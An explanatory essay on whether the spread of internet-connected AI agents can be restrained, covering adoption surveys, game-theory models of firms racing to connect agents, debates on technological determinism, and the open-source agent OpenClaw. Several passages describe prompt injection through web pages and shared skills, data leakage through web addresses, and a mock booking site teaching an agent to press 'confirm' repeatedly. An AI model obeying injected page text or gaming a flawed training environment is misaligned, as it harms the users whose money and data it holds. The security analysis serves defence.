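# How far the spread of internet-connected AI agents can be restrained

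## What it means to connect an AI agent to the internet

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer) or a payment account. A chatbot can answer a question about flights, while an agent can also book one by searching for it, filling in the passenger's name and paying. Agents spread quickly in 2026. That year, AI laboratories cut some of their own models off from the live internet, banks and shops turned agents away, and lawmakers proposed powers to shut agents down. Whether anyone can hold back the spread, or commercial pressure makes it unstoppable, depends a good deal on what "connected" and "hold back" mean.

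The word "agent" has no agreed definition. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes degrees of agency, which increase as a system's goals and environment become more complex, as it plans and adapts more on its own, and as it acts more directly instead of advising a person who then acts. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) contrasts agents with older online automation, such as trading bots and ad-buying software. People fixed those programs' objectives and permitted actions in advance, so an observer could mostly list what they might do. Nobody can do this for an agent, because it works out its intermediate steps as it goes.

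### How an agent books a flight

Suppose a traveller tells an AI assistant, "Find me a flight to Lisbon on Friday for under €300 and book it." The assistant is built around a large language model of the sort behind ChatGPT, which produces text. A fairly simple program, which engineers call scaffolding, connects the model to tools such as a browser. The scaffolding sends the model the traveller's request and a description of the available tools. The model returns a line of text requesting one of them, for instance to open an airline's search page with particular dates. The scaffolding turns that line into a real command, the browser loads the page, and the page's contents, including the fares, go back to the model. If the Friday flights all cost too much, the model may try another airport. This loop of acting and observing continues until the booking is complete, the agent gets stuck, or it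 reaches a limit that somebody set.

To finish the booking on the airline's site, the agent needs the traveller's credentials: a password or a stored session that keeps the traveller signed in, and a card number. With these the agent can do whatever the account allows, though the model itself hasn't changed. The agent's connection to the internet lies in the parts around the model, so a developer can remove the browser, a traveller can withhold the card, and an airline can block the agent, all without altering the model.

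An agent can make a mistake on any pass through the loop. In 2024, Toner and colleagues asked one to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. If an agent gets 95% of its steps right and a booking takes 20 independent steps, it finishes without a mistake in about 36% of attempts (0.95 to the power of 20). At 99% per step, the figure rises to 82%. Real agents notice and repair some errors, so this calculation understates their success rate, but it explains why modest gains in reliability can turn an experimental agent into a usable product.

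One account traces the present wave to 2023, when open-source projects such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI wrapped a language model in software that let it browse the web and run code. Those agents usually got stuck, but they showed that the gap between writing text and taking actions might be much smaller than people had assumed. In May 2024 Microsoft promised tools that would need less human intervention, and Google previewed an agent that could return a pair of shoes by finding the receipt, filling in the form and scheduling the pickup. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, treats Google's Deep Research as a prototypical agent. Deep Research searches the web repeatedly and assembles a report without anyone approving the steps in between. According to Rijo (2026), in *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*, Google's AI Mode began booking restaurant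 tables for American users in November 2025 and reached Britain in April 2026, and ChatGPT gained table booking through Yelp that August.

### Degrees of connection

The same assistant can have more or less of the internet within reach, and every further degree lets new things go wrong.

An AI agent with no network connection works from what its model learned in training and any files the user provides. If a traveller asks how to get to Lisbon, it can describe the usual routes but may be wrong about them. The possible harms are bad advice and damage to files on the machine where the agent runs, and a person still has to act on the advice before it affects anyone else.

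An offline copy of the web consists of stored pages and simulated sites on which an agent can practise without touching real ones. On a mock airline site, for example, the agent can choose a seat and pay with invented money. The fares are out of date, so this is no use to a traveller, but a developer can use it to train and test the agent. Such training can create a new danger if the mock site has no penalty for duplicate bookings, because the agent may learn to press "confirm" repeatedly until something happens. The copy also protects outsiders only as long as the agent can't reach the real internet from it.

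With live read-only access, the agent may retrieve information from a service, such as current fares, but may not change anything or move money. This is fairly safe, with two exceptions. First, a page can contain text aimed at the agent, such as an instruction to recommend one airline whatever the price. The agent may comply, because the model receives the page's contents and the traveller's wishes in the same stream of text. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Second, every page request also sends information out, so an agent that can only read can still leak a passport number by including it in a web address. Heavy reading also loads servers that somebody else pays for. This is a small example of an external cost, meaning harm that falls on people other than those who chose the activity and profit from it.

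Live access with actions means that the agent can submit forms, send messages or upload code, and so change other people's systems. Even without an account, it might hold seats it will never buy, flood a complaints desk, or probe a site for weaknesses. Its mistakes can take effect without a human carrying them out. Toner and colleagues point out that how much an agent can do depends partly on whether it works through APIs (interfaces that accept a fixed set of requests from other programs) or can use the open internet freely. An airline's API might offer only "search", "hold" and "cancel", whereas a browser offers nearly everything a human visitor could click.

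An agent that also has the customer's password and money can buy a non-refundable ticket for the wrong Friday. Anyone who misleads it, for example with a doctored page, can use the traveller's authority, and the airline sees what looks like an ordinary purchase by a signed-in customer. Tang and Saadé observe that accountability no longer rests on a single click or moment of authorization, and they recommend that services be able to revoke permission as the agent's behaviour and the risk change. *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents*, published by The Paypers, covers an October 2026 survey by SEON, a fraud-prevention company, in which 885 Americans gave an opinion on who should answer for an agent's fraudulent transaction. Of these, 65% named the company behind the agent and 14% named themselves.

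### Who can refuse a connection

Several actors stand between the model and the airline's booking system. Any of them can allow or refuse the connection, but each can be bypassed.

| Actor | What it can do | Where its reach ends |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Leave out the browser, or block certain requests | Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run |
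| Distributor of the software | Remove an agent from an app store or code library | Copies that users install from elsewhere |
| Employer | Bar agents from work machines and accounts | Staff who use their own |
| Website | Refuse automated visits, logins or purchases | Agents that run in the customer's own browser and resemble the customer |
| Bank | Decline the payment or the login | Anything that costs no money and needs no account |
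| Network operator | Block traffic to or from an address | Encrypted traffic, in which an agent looks much like a person |
| State | Oblige any of the others to refuse, and punish those who do not | Its borders, and its capacity to enforce |

Employers have less control over workers' use of AI than an office policy might suggest. Ipsos (2026) polled Americans in March for the research institute Epoch AI. Of the 373 respondents who had used AI for work in the past week, half had used their own subscription or no subscription, and 33% had used only a service that their employer paid for or supplied. A developer's refusal also does little to restrain the use of OpenClaw, an agent that anyone can run.

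Websites are the point of control nearest to the harm, and they disagree about how to use that control. Retailers set different limits on outside agents, meaning agents that act for a customer on a site or account whose operator did not supply them. Amazon blocks them, as PYMNTS reported in *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), and some sites refuse products such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. Shahidi and colleagues expect decisions to admit or exclude rival agents to affect how much competition there is and who receives the gains. A refusal may therefore protect the customer, the shop's own assistant, or both.

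### What restraint can aim at

Restraint is a decision to delay, limit or forgo a technology, or a use of it, despite an incentive to proceed. It can have four aims, which are easily confused. Stopping means that agents do not book flights at all. Delaying means that they start later, perhaps once airlines can recognise them. Narrowing permits only some uses, so that an agent may compare fares but not pay. Attaching conditions lets it pay if, for example, the traveller approves each purchase and the developer covers losses from the agent's errors. The case for conditions does not depend on whether agents can be stopped, and a working licensing scheme does not prove that a ban would hold.

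### The adoption curve

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through its possible users over time, as distinct from its invention or first sale. On a graph the share of people using a technology often traces an S: slow at the start, then steep, then flat. The simplest explanation is contagion. People take a thing up from others who already have it, so the number of new users depends both on how many users there are and on how many people remain to be won over. In symbols,

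dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

where N is the share of people using the technology, r sets the pace, and K is the ceiling at which use levels off. While N is small the bracket is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. As N nears K, growth dies away.

Early adoption figures provide a lot of information about the growth rate, r, but hardly any about the ceiling, K. Suppose two technologies each start with 1% of adults and roughly double in the first year (r = 0.69), but one has a ceiling of 90% and the other a ceiling of 20%. After two years, 3.9% of adults use the first and 3.5% use the second, a gap that an ordinary survey could not detect. After ten years, the shares are 83% and just under 20%. Inferring from fast early growth that everybody will become a user therefore relies on an assumption about the ceiling.

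Restraint can act on r or K. A delay lowers r for a while without changing K. Narrowing lowers K for the excluded use, and an effective ban brings it close to zero. Conditions could raise or lower K, since an approval step annoys some customers and reassures others. Reassurance seems to matter a good deal in shopping. The marketing company Zeta asked 2,000 Americans who already use AI for shopping about letting it buy holiday gifts within a budget. The Paypers reported in *Zeta survey on AI holiday shopping* that 9% would allow purchases without reviewing each one, and another 50% would allow them if they approved each one first.

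### How many people use agents

Published figures for agent use in 2026 range from under a tenth of American adults to more than two-thirds, mostly because they count different things. The most reliable comes from a March Ipsos poll, which used a panel recruited by random sampling of addresses. Of the 1,032 respondents who had used an AI service in the past week, 48% had ever had an AI search the web, and 9% had ever used a system that completed tasks autonomously. Past-week users were about half of all adults, so roughly one adult in twenty had used such an autonomous system. That estimate includes people who had tried one only once, but excludes anyone who had tried one and used no AI that week.

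In a June survey of 7,675 adults by the public relations firm Channel V Media, 8% of adults and 7% of employees reported currently using "agentic AI", and 40% said they would hand an agent at least one everyday task. Rijo cautions that the firm sells services to help clients appear in AI answers, and that the 40% counts anyone who ticked at least one item on a list. The most popular item, booking a restaurant, drew 12%.

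SEON's October survey produced a very different figure, with 68% of adults using an AI agent every week for a personal task. In February, Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* had put the share who ever use even a chatbot at about half, up from a third in 2024. Eight months of growth is unlikely to explain the gap. More likely, many SEON respondents counted chatbots as agents. Only 15% of them would share financial information with an agent, which rules out the fullest degree of connection for most of them.

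Routine use is harder to measure than trial, even for ordinary chatbots. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* found that 24% were daily users in February. Two weeks later, Ipsos asked adults on how many days of the past week they had used AI, and only about 8% answered six or seven. Pew asked people to describe a habit, while Ipsos asked them to count days, which probably overstates use less. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* found that the share on this stricter measure had risen to 19% by August. That is very fast growth, but it covers AI use generally and doesn't count agents separately.

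Shoppers use AI for advice far more than they let it buy for them. In *From Prompt to Purchase*, an August survey of 2,191 American consumers by PYMNTS, 23% named AI as their main starting point for researching online purchases, yet 60% of the latest AI-assisted purchases went through Amazon, which blocks outside agents. The agency VML surveyed 28,000 people in 17 countries and found that 82% used AI, but AI engines accounted for 2.7% of the purchase stage (Marketing Brew, *Global consumers are using AI, but it hasn’t yet translated to shopping*, 2026).

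The most informative figures on workplace use concern tasks that AI has taken over. In July, Epoch AI asked 1,106 employed Americans whether AI now does all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to pass to a colleague or contractor. One in five said yes for at least one of ten tasks, most often data analysis, at 7%. The survey counts workers, so it does not measure the share of firms that run agents, and an AI that analyses a spreadsheet may have no live internet connection.

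Most of the evidence on how widely agents could spread concerns chatbots. In Pew Research Center's *Why Don't Some People Use Chatbots?* (2026), 67% of non-users said they were unlikely to start using chatbots within a year, and 5% said they were very likely to. Lack of interest was the most common major reason for not using them, at 60%, followed by worry about personal information, at 54%. Intentions can change, particularly once employers or airlines build a tool into something people already use. But an agent that makes bookings and payments needs more of the personal information that many non-users are reluctant to give.

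## The argument that market pressure makes the spread unstoppable

Plenty of people have no wish to give an agent their card number. Those who expect agents to spread anyway put less weight on what the public wants than on competition between firms. Their argument has four premises:

1. An AI agent connected to the live internet is worth more than an unconnected one.
2. A firm that connects its agents takes business from firms that do not.
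3. Rival firms cannot agree to hold back.
4. If some firms did hold back, others would supply the same thing.

If all of these are true, a firm that declines to connect its agents loses customers without preventing anything. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend most of this argument in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They argue that the choice between building agents that replace workers and tools that assist them is a false one, because agents offer so much more than tools that somebody will build them. The only real decision, they say, is whether to go first. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers may delay the water but can't keep it from reaching the valley floor.

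The conclusion that the spread is unstoppable is a strong form of technological determinism, the view that technologies develop and spread by their own logic, whatever societies choose. The four premises are more modest, because they concern what firms stand to gain or lose by connecting agents to the internet. If those gains and losses change, the outcome may change too.

### A game between two firms

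Suppose two travel websites sell the same flights, and each has an AI assistant. A site can hold back, so that its assistant only gives advice, or it can connect the assistant to airlines' live systems to book and pay for flights. The numbers here are invented. If both sites hold back, each earns 6. If only one connects, it earns 9, and its rival loses customers to it and earns 2. If both connect, each earns 7, since both save on staff but neither wins customers from the other. A site that connects also pays L, its liability for harm its assistant causes.

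| | B holds back | B connects |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: 6, B: 6 | A: 2, B: 9 − L |
| **A connects** | A: 9 − L, B: 2 | A: 7 − L, B: 7 − L |

If B holds back, A earns 9 − L by connecting and 6 by holding back, so connecting earns A more when L is below 3. If B connects, A earns 7 − L by connecting and 2 by holding back, so connecting earns A more when L is below 5. B faces the same choice.

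| Liability L | What the sites do | What each earns |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Both connect | More than 6, so both gain |
| Between 1 and 3 | Both connect | Between 4 and 6, so both lose |
| Between 3 and 5 | Each does what it expects the other to do | 6 if both hold back, between 2 and 4 if both connect |
| Above 5 | Both hold back | 6 |

When L is 2, for example, both sites connect and earn 5 each. Each would have earned 6 if neither had connected, but a site that held back alone would earn only 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is roughly what people mean by a race that nobody can leave without losing out. It arises only when L is between 1 and 3. If liability is lower, neither site regrets connecting, and if it is higher, the sites have at least one stable way to stay out.

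When L is between 3 and 5, A's better choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will connect with probability p, A does better by connecting when p is greater than (L − 3)/2. With L at 4, A connects if it thinks B is more likely than not to do so. A site that hears from everyone that connected agents are inevitable may connect for that reason alone, and so may its rival, though both would earn more if both stayed out.

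Something similar has happened with weapons. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) recalls Albert Einstein's letter of August 1939, which warned President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines. The warning eventually led to the Manhattan Project, which aimed to build the bomb before Germany did, but Germany never made a sustained attempt. The essay opens with Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen's remark that even if technology doesn't drive history, powerful people's belief that it does can have real effects.

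The payoffs so far include only the sites' own profits. Suppose each connecting site's agents also cause 8 units of harm to outsiders, such as hotels that lose rooms to mistaken bookings, and the law makes the site pay for 2 of those units. L is then 2, so both sites connect.

| Sites that connect | Profits before liability | Harm to outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12 | 0 | 12 |
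| One | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Both | 14 | 16 | −2 |

The payment of 2 doesn't affect the total, because it only moves money from the site to the people its agents harmed. After compensation, the two sites together are 2 worse off than if both had held back, and outsiders are 12 worse off. Neither site would connect if each had to pay for all 8, or for any amount above 5, so liability can change the outcome without covering all the harm.

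Shahidi and colleagues point out that adopting agents can be rational for every consumer and firm and still leave them worse off than they could have been, particularly where agents affect people other than their users. But the game's totals omit what travellers gain. If connection were worth more than 7 to each site's customers, the total would be highest with both sites connected, despite the harm. The game shows that competition can push firms into a bad outcome, but whether the spread of agents is one depends on benefits and harms that nobody has measured well.

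### What a connection adds

In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could remain a tool. A tool works out which action would be best and shows it to a person, who decides whether to carry it out. His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes but does not drive the car. The essayist Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, that agents would outcompete tools commercially and be more intelligent.

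The commercial argument is that people slow processes down. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else, even infinitely, makes the process at most 1/h times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Gwern applies it to high-frequency trading, where a firm could never more than double its speed if a human overseer were responsible for half the delay. People may also add errors. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By around 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of the human's mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Barnett and colleagues make a similar case with housework: a person has to be in the room to use a vacuum cleaner, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody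 there.

These examples all involve speed or constant repetition. A traveller who checks a flight before paying loses two minutes a few times a year. Removing that check is worth little to the traveller but much more to a company that books ten thousand trips a month.

Shahidi and colleagues also expect the complexity of people's preferences to be a key predictor of where agents catch on. Selling a house mostly involves a trade-off between price and speed, which an owner can explain to an agent in a sentence. Buying one involves commuting time, schools, noise, light and dozens of other things that the buyer may not be able to put into words. The researchers think people will accept a somewhat worse decision if it saves them enough effort, and will use agents for things they would never have attempted themselves. For example, an agent can ask forty hotels for a quote at almost no extra cost.

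Gwern also makes a more ambitious argument about intelligence. A system that can act should learn faster and answer better than one that takes whatever it is given, because it can choose which data to study, how long to think and what to look up. Gwern also argues that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act and so work as a tool.

Gwern notes that the proof assumes the agent has learned when not to act. It also assumes that an unused ability does no harm, which is doubtful on the live internet. A doctored web page can trick an agent into spending a traveller's money only if the agent holds the traveller's card.

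A larger difficulty is that most of the actions Gwern lists take place inside a model or during its training. AlphaGo, for instance, first learned to predict moves from records of human Go games, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, without acting on anything outside the game. This is good evidence that acting makes systems more capable, but weak evidence that they need the live internet to improve. A developer might get much of the same benefit from an offline copy of the web, though an agent would still need a live connection to check today's fares or buy a ticket.

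Even people who want AI development halted accept that there is commercial demand for agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote a book that argues for stopping work on superhuman AI. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, explains that laboratories are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that narrow tools would instead win out economically, whatever the advantages of agency. But the value of connecting agents to the internet seems well established for many tasks, even if it varies widely. Gwern claims only that the pressure to use agents will always be there, and allows that regulation or fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop" their adoption.

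### Whether firms that hold back lose their customers

A product's value doesn't force anybody to adopt it unless refusing has consequences. The political scientist Allan Dafoe described what those might be in a 2015 paper, *On Technological Determinism*. He complained that scholars used the term mainly to dismiss one another's claims, and he looked for a version of the idea that could be true. The version he proposed relies on economic and military competition. Societies may try whatever technologies they like, but those that choose less effective ones lose markets or wars, or else copy their rivals. Eventually the survivors resemble one another, and an observer could conclude that the technology had dictated the result, though Dafoe's account doesn't require technology to have a will of its own.

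Dafoe also argued that determinists and their critics can both be right under different conditions, especially at different scales. Competition may leave little room for choice over a century and across the whole world, while managers and customers of a single company may have a great deal of choice over five years.

Competition works this way only if rivals meet, the technology brings its adopters a net benefit, and customers or territory pass from one rival to another. A case in Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, shows what can happen when these conditions aren't met. People in ancient Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys, and the Maya built raised roads, one of them more than sixty miles long and almost perfectly straight, yet nobody there used carts. Some historians blame the lack of draught animals, but Drago points out that people could have pushed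 carts themselves, and that the Incas loaded their llamas without ever harnessing them to anything. He takes this as evidence that civilisations choose which technologies to adopt. The case also fits Dafoe's account, since there was no neighbour with carts to take their trade.

For connected agents, the weakest part of the argument is probably the assumption that customers will switch sites. In the two-firm game, a site that held back alone lost two-thirds of its profit. Suppose instead that customers are loyal, so a site that connects alone earns 7 and its rival still earns 5.5. Connecting then raises a site's profit only if L is below 1 when the rival holds back, or below 1.5 when the rival connects. A liability of 1.5 would be enough to keep both sites from connecting, compared with 5 in the original game. There is also no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because no value of L forces both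 sites to connect and leaves both worse off.

Amazon, the largest online retailer in the United States, blocks outside agents without any obvious loss of business. In the August survey by PYMNTS, it still took 60% of the latest AI-assisted purchases, so its customers look fairly loyal. But Amazon has enormous advantages, and a small shop that turned agents away might do much worse. Shoppers who use AI for research also may not yet want it to pay for them.

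Barnett and colleagues concede that societies can easily constrain a technology when a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price. They think full automation has no such substitute, but many uses of a connected agent do. An assistant that finds the flight, fills in the form and leaves the traveller to press "pay" does most of what a fully connected agent does, and few customers would leave an airline over that last click. An agent that watches ten thousand accounts overnight for fraud has no comparable substitute, because nobody is awake to approve its actions. By their test, some connections should be much easier to restrict than others.

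They also argue that any nation that chooses not to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind. This may well be true of AI as a whole, but not necessarily of each use. A country could run its factories and laboratories with AI and still forbid agents from moving money out of bank accounts.

### Whether rivals can agree to hold back

Many people doubt that everyone involved could agree to limit AI agents. The entrepreneur Faisal Hoque, in Communications of the ACM's *The Rise of the AI-Enabled Agentic Internet*, divides responsibility among governments, the companies that build agents, and the developers and users who work with them. He thinks they probably couldn't all agree on limits. *AGI isn't just a technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it implausible that humanity will collectively stop short of building fully agentic AI, and cites Gwern's essay in support. Both claims are judgments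 about how people behave, and neither source offers much evidence.

The game gives some idea of what an agreement would have to overcome. With L at 2, a site that keeps a promise to hold back earns 6, and a site that breaks it earns 7 while its rival is still holding back. If they play once, both break it. But firms compete year after year. Suppose each site threatens to connect permanently if the other does. Breaking the promise then brings 7 in the first year and 5 in every year after that. If a site values each year's profit at a fraction d of the previous year's, keeping the promise pays when

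6/(1 − d) ≥ 7 + 5d/(1 − d)

which simplifies to d ≥ 1/2. Any firm that cares at least half as much about next year as about this one would keep its word.

Rival firms might keep their agents offline if each expects the others to retaliate by connecting theirs, but this restraint is harder to sustain in real markets. The threat works only if each firm can tell fairly soon that another has connected, and a website often can't distinguish an agent from a person. With fifty firms instead of two, the other forty-nine may not think it worth connecting just to punish one small firm for doing so. A start-up that will run out of money in six months has little reason to care about retaliation years later. An agreement between competitors to withhold a product may also break competition law.

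Restraint doesn't always require agreement, however. A state that raises L above 5 gives each site a reason to hold back, whatever the other does, so the sites don't have to trust each other. This works only for firms within the state's reach. Hoque himself says that nobody can have a kill switch for all AI, since that would mean switching off the entire network, but that a company can have one for a specific application in a specific setting. Similarly, a bank can refuse payments that agents try to make from accounts it holds, without waiting for an international agreement.

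In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, the researcher Kulveit replies to Barnett and colleagues, objecting to the assumption that humanity's ability to coordinate is fixed. He grants that humanity is not a very coordinated agent today, but he sees a trend towards a civilisation that acts more deliberately and could choose its path through the available technologies. This is a fair reply to the claim that rivals can never agree, but a much weaker one to the claim that they are unlikely to agree in the next few years, because the post gives little reason to expect the change soon enough to matter for agents.

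### "Someone will" and "nearly everyone will"

Barnett and colleagues say that if one firm declines to build something, somebody else will build it, and a good deal of history supports them. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. When the prerequisites for an invention exist, several people often find it at about the same time, so one inventor's refusal may delay it very little.

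Drago replies that invention is different from diffusion. The fact that two people can invent a telephone in the same year doesn't show how many households will want one. He also complains that the determinist position can't be falsified. If a society goes without some technology for a thousand years, a determinist can say that the technology will arrive eventually, or that it must not have offered a decisive advantage. The complaint is fair against a claim with no date, but a forecast that most American adults will let agents pay for things by 2030 could be proven wrong.

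Drago also makes an argument about scarce talent, which applies better to building AI models than to connecting them to the internet. Few people can improve the most advanced systems, he says, citing a billion-dollar offer from Meta that a single researcher turned down. If such people declined to work on something, replacing them would be slow and expensive. But connecting an existing model takes only a fairly simple program. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, strengthen the case that restraint is futile. In his newsletter *Import AI 443*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) discusses Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post to each other. Once open-weight models are good enough to support agents like these, Clark writes, the ability to control them through proprietary platforms "drops to zero", and they will spread as far as the available computing power allows.

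That covers only the control a company has over a model on its own servers. A downloaded agent still has to get past the airline's login page and the customer's bank. Clark's own qualification also matters, because computing power costs money and somebody has to supply it.

It can be almost certain that at least one firm will connect an agent to a risky service even when most firms will not. Suppose 100 firms decide independently, and each has a 5% chance of connecting one. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%, but on average only five do.

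Firms don't really decide independently, so the argument depends on the claim that firms without agents lose business. If the first five firms to adopt agents take customers from the others, some of the others will follow, and then more. If they don't, the number may stay near five. The availability of open-weight models makes it very likely that someone will connect an agent to almost anything, but it is much weaker evidence that nearly everyone will.

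Which prediction matters depends on the harm. If one agent in the wrong hands could shut down a hospital's computers, keeping 95% of firms from using agents offers little protection. If the harm consists of overloaded websites, mistaken purchases and disputed card payments, it grows with the number of agents, and holding use at 5% would avoid most of it. People arguing about restraint often overlook this difference. They dispute whether somebody will always run an agent or whether most people can be kept from doing so, although both are true.

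### How fast institutions let a technology spread

Even if competition eventually favours connected agents, they may take a long time to spread. In his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, based on a 2025 paper he wrote with Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan expects the effects of AI to unfold over decades and stresses the big gap between AI models and useful products. The two computer scientists separate invention, innovation and diffusion. A law firm example on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, illustrates the difference. Creating a better language model is invention, using it to build a better research tool for lawyers is innovation, and persuading many law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

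Even very fast progress at the first of these stages may not speed up the last. Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that adoption depends on how quickly people can change their behaviour and organisations can work out new business models. However capable the model, an airline that wants to accept bookings from agents still has to decide who pays for a wrong ticket, retrain its call centre and renegotiate with its card processor. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't regard the outcome as settled in advance. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, quotes a passage of theirs that "rejects technological determinism" and gives institutions a role in shaping where AI goes.

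Adoption data for 2026 partly support both sides. Near-daily use of AI among American adults more than doubled between the early spring and August, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that habits change slowly. But far fewer adults used agents, which, unlike chatbots, often require someone else's cooperation. In March, only about one adult in twenty had used AI in the past week and had ever tried a system that completes tasks autonomously. Narayanan and Kapoor's account would predict this difference, though agents are also newer and less reliable than chatbots, which alone might explain it.

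According to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Assistants could book restaurant tables by then, but Amazon and some other sites blocked outside agents, and only 9% of the AI-using shoppers in Zeta's survey would let AI buy holiday gifts without reviewing each purchase. An assistant capable of buying a pair of shoes may still fail because the shop blocks it. That failure would be an unfair test of the model's ability, but it counts fully as evidence about how quickly agents can spread.

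Friction of this kind slows adoption without reducing how many people eventually adopt the technology, so slow diffusion alone does not amount to restraint. The delay still matters because people can use it to write rules, build safer versions or change what firms have to pay for.

The historian of technology Thomas Hughes gave a reason to think that a technology's early years matter most. In his theory of technological momentum, technology and society influence each other in ways that change over time. People can deliberately control the use and scope of a young technology, but as it matures it becomes entangled with other equipment, organisations and habits, and a large system then becomes hard to steer. For example, many cities on the West Coast of the United States, unlike older ones on the East Coast, grew up around the car, so their residents would now find it very difficult to do without.

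Suppose the two travel sites have both connected their agents and dismissed their telephone staff, and that going back would cost a site 2 in hiring and rebuilding. A site that disconnected while its rival stayed connected would earn 2, less that cost, leaving nothing. It would therefore stay connected unless L rose above 7. If it had never connected, an L of 5 would have been enough to keep it out. A liability rule strong enough to prevent the spread of agents in 2026 might therefore be too weak to reverse it ten years later.

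Established systems can also slow the spread of agents. Banks and shops built their password, card payment and fraud check systems around human customers, and replacing them would be costly. The owners of these systems therefore have some power over how agents connect, as long as customers still need the old systems to buy anything.

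## OpenClaw, an agent that anyone can run

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent that people install on their own computers. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025 and changed its name several times before settling on OpenClaw at the end of January. In February he joined OpenAI and announced that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. He couldn't have withdrawn the software, because its licence lets anyone copy, change and share the code, and by 2 March users of the code-sharing site GitHub had made 47,700 copies. The premise that others will supply what some withhold is therefore true for agents of this kind, so any restraint has to act on something other than the software.

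### What it does on the user's machine

OpenClaw runs the same loop of acting and observing as the flight-booking assistant, but the user hosts the scaffolding. A program called the gateway runs in the background and connects a messaging app, a language model and a set of tools. When a user sends a WhatsApp message asking the agent to check in for a flight, the gateway passes the message to the model and carries out the model's requests on the user's computer. The model itself often runs on servers operated by its developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) lists shopping, sending email, and reading and writing files among OpenClaw's other abilities.

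To be useful in this way, the agent needs the user's private data, a way to send messages out, and access to pages and emails written by strangers. This combination exposes private data to prompt injection, and one researcher called it a "lethal trifecta". Accidents also happen without an attacker, as when one user reported that the agent sent hundreds of unwanted messages after it gained access to iMessage.

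People extend OpenClaw with add-ons called skills. A skill is mainly a file of instructions in ordinary language, sometimes with scripts, for doing a particular job. Users share skills through ClawHub, a public registry where anyone can upload one. According to *VeriGrey* (2026), the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub lets an agent find and install new skills by itself, so the agent may follow instructions that its user never chose.

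### How far it spread

Nobody knows how many people use OpenClaw. It runs on private machines and no company keeps a list of customers, so most published figures measure something other than the number of users.

The most common measure of OpenClaw's popularity is its number of GitHub stars, which are bookmarks that any account holder can add with a click. Palo Alto Networks reported more than 85,000 stars at the end of January, after about a week of viral attention, and there were 247,000 by 2 March. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) reports more than 2 million monthly active users but doesn't explain how they were counted. Universitas Gadjah Mada, an Indonesian university, reports more than 2 million visits in one week. The figure for users may have come from this count of visits, but a person can visit a website many times without installing anything.

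The registry provides better evidence. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, worked out that ClawHub had 33,399 skills in March. They counted 65,175 on 22 June and 68,096 on 14 July, so net growth fell from about 350 skills a day in the spring to about 130 a day in early summer. Work on OpenClaw itself also slowed after rising through the spring. Programmers recorded 2,151 changes to its code in December, 16,832 in May and 7,124 in June. Users had downloaded skills 62 million times by June, but half of all skills had 515 downloads or fewer, and a download doesn't show that anyone used the skill.

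The period of fastest adoption may have been ending, or people may have kept using their agents after they stopped writing add-ons for them. If demand did slow, it's hard to say whether restraint contributed much. More of the skills listed in June dated from March than from any other month, and Chinese authorities also acted against OpenClaw in March. But Xiong and Zhang didn't test for a cause, and crazes often end without government action.

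### Exposed installations

The gateway is supposed to take instructions only from the computer it runs on. Many users have set it up, often by accident, so that anyone on the internet can reach it.

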